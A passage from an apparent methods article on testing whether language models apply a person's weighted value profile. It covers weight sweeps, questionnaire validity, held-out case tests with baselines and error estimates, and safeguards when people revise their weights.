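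Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play. But a person who strongly values achievement may still put family first in some situations, so part of the drop could reflect a realistic view of people. When applying a profile, it is safer to ask the model which action best fits the priorities than to ask it to role-play the person.

Neither study tested whether models use weights proportionally, for example by giving a value weighted 0.4 twice as much influence as one weighted 0.2. A developer can check this by changing one weight at a time. In the expense case, the developer could raise loyalty's weight from 0.10 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05 and split the rest equally among the other values. A model that follows the weights should switch once, from reporting to not reporting, at around 0.3. The switch may happen at a slightly different weight than the formula predicts, because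 the model may judge the stakes differently when it reads the whole case.

The developer should then repeat the test with the more distant friend, for whom the formula's verdict switches at 0.455. If the model's verdict still switches at 0.3, the model is probably putting the top-ranked value first and ignoring how much is at stake. If the model fails, the developer can calculate S outside the model or name only the relevant priorities in the prompt. Naming only the relevant priorities worked better than giving a full profile in the experiment on personalized advice.

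### Why a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence

A developer might instead give the model a person's profile, have it fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), and compare its answers with the person's. A close match would show that the model can describe the person's values but would reveal little about how the model judges cases.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two versions of the PVQ. They also measured how likely each model was to answer real questions with responses that earlier research with people had linked to particular values. The two questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values (an average correlation of 0.74), but these rankings had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking based on its responses.

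One probable cause is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. The models could usually identify the value behind a PVQ item but almost never the value behind a realistic response. Prompts that described a demographic group, such as older or right-wing people, also moved the questionnaire answers in roughly the direction that real groups differ, but they didn't do this for the realistic responses. Song and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to prewritten responses, so models might behave differently when writing freely.

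People's questionnaire answers don't match their choices very well either. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's PVQ scores and the values reflected in their choices, compared with 0.32 for models. The analysis included only 47 people, but the result suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the questionnaires themselves.

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tried to bring six open models' answers closer to those of 1,282 Norwegians. Three of the models failed the attention checks, yet their flat answers fell near the human average and could have been mistaken for human-like ones. For the other three, a short description of a typical Norwegian respondent reduced the distance from the human average by 25% to 52%, or 44% to 77% when measured as squared distance.

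The description also told the models to hold a moderate moral outlook, so they may have moved closer to the average just by giving less extreme answers. Reversing the answer scale cut Gemma 4's squared distance by 48%, about as much as the description did (44%). Andersen and Dichas also tried changing the models' internal states. Pushing Gemma 4 toward loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points but also raised its authority score by 8.4, so the method couldn't adjust one foundation separately.

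### A test with 20 held-out cases

A better test uses held-out cases, which the developer keeps back while building the profile. It has five steps:

1. Pick 20 cases at random from the kind the model will judge, and don't use them to set the weights.
2. Ask the person to judge them without seeing any model's verdict, and again in a different order about a week later.
3. Run the model on every case with the person's profile, with no profile, with equal weights and with another person's profile.
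4. Count how many of the person's first verdicts each version matches.
5. For each mismatch, calculate S to find out whether the profile or the model caused it.

A real person has to judge the verdicts. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the four models. Even after reading the participant's own conversations, it picked their favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings had the same top choice 69% of the time. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, but they would need to pass the same comparison before replacing people.

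Suppose the results for one person are:

| Version | Verdicts matched out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No profile | 12 |
| Another person's profile | 12 |
| Equal weights | 13 |
| The person's own profile | 15 |
| The person's own verdicts a week later | 16 |

Running the model without a profile shows how often it would agree with the person anyway. Running it with a profile that weights all values equally shows whether it helps to list the person's values without saying which matter most. Equal weights can be hard to improve on, since weighted sums often predict well even when the weights are rough, as Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

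Comparing the person's profile with someone else's shows whether the weights describe this individual or just people in general. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling stated priorities among participants 1,000 times. With the text measures, people's own priorities did not reliably predict their ratings better than the shuffled ones. Another person may happen to have similar values, so it is better to average the results for several other people. If the developer has a community profile, it should be a baseline too.

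At 75% agreement over 20 cases, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so 20 cases can expose a very bad profile but can't confirm a small improvement. The two-case lead over equal weights is therefore weak evidence that the person's own profile is better. If the two profiles gave different verdicts in only four cases, the person's own profile was right in three of them, and random guessing would do at least that well 31% of the time.

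Halving the standard error would take 80 cases, and few people will judge that many. A developer with 50 users can instead pool their results to get 1,000 verdicts, which is enough to evaluate the elicitation method even if the individual profiles remain uncertain. The developer can also add ten cases in which the person's profile and equal weights give opposite verdicts. These cases are more informative about the weights, but the developer should report them separately because they are harder than the usual ones.

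The practical ceiling on how often a profile can match a person's verdicts is how often the person gives the same verdicts a week later. In the example this is 80%, so a profile that matches 75% has little room to improve. A perfect profile could do slightly better than 80% because it would always give the person's usual answer. The ceiling is about 89% if every case is equally unstable, but stays at 80% if the person is certain about most cases and answers the rest at random with equal odds. These limits are approximate because the retest figure has a standard error of about nine points.

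Checking whether a profile's verdict matches one the person reached independently is a stricter test than asking whether they approve of it. A long or flattering explanation may lead people to accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. In PRISM-X, an extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by 1.57. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with 2.3 more rating points, after accounting for length.

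A developer who also wants to measure acceptance can show each person two unlabeled verdicts, one from that person's profile and one from someone else's, and ask which they accept. The verdicts' explanations should be equally long and similar in tone. This comparison is best done after the person has judged the cases independently.

### Revising weights after seeing verdicts

When someone rejects a verdict, they should be able to see how much each value contributed and correct whatever is wrong. Suppose the case is about whether to inform on a friend. If the model exaggerated what the friend stands to lose, the person can correct the relevance score without changing the weights. If they would never inform on a friend, they need an exception instead of a higher weight. They should change a weight only if the trade-off itself seems wrong.

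People seem to welcome this kind of involvement. PRISM-X participants gave personalization an average acceptability of 74 out of 100 when it is based on preferences they state or responses they rate, and 53 when it infers preferences from data such as demographics or chat history. Corrections can also make a profile more accurate, as they did in the study of everyday dilemmas.

People may adjust the weights until they get the answer they want. An employee with equal weights who doesn't want to report a friend only has to raise loyalty from 0.25 to 0.30. The employee may not realize they are doing this, because people making a decision can start to give more importance to whatever supports the option they already favor. The profile would then justify the employee's choice without providing any independent advice.

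But changing a weight after seeing a verdict can be legitimate. People may not know what a weight of 0.25 implies until they see it applied, and an unwelcome verdict can reveal a mistake in the profile. The developer can help people tell whether they are correcting a mistake or making an exception by showing which other verdicts would change. Raising loyalty to 0.30 leaves the verdict on the more distant friend unchanged, while raising it to 0.50 protects that friend too. The program could also ask people whether they would accept a colleague using the new weights to protect someone who had cheated them. If they wouldn't, they probably want an exception for their friend rather than a change in their priorities.

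Keeping revisions separate from live decisions also helps. People could review their weights using past cases in which they have nothing to gain, and a change made during a live case could apply only to later ones. The program should keep the old profile and the reason for each change, so that the person can undo a revision they regret.

A held-out case is no longer a fair test of a profile once the person has used it to revise their weights. Suppose a person tries ten versions of their profile on the same 20 cases, and each version would match 70% of their verdicts in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will match about 85% of those cases by luck. The developer should therefore test the revised profile on new cases, and have the person judge them before seeing what the new weights recommend.
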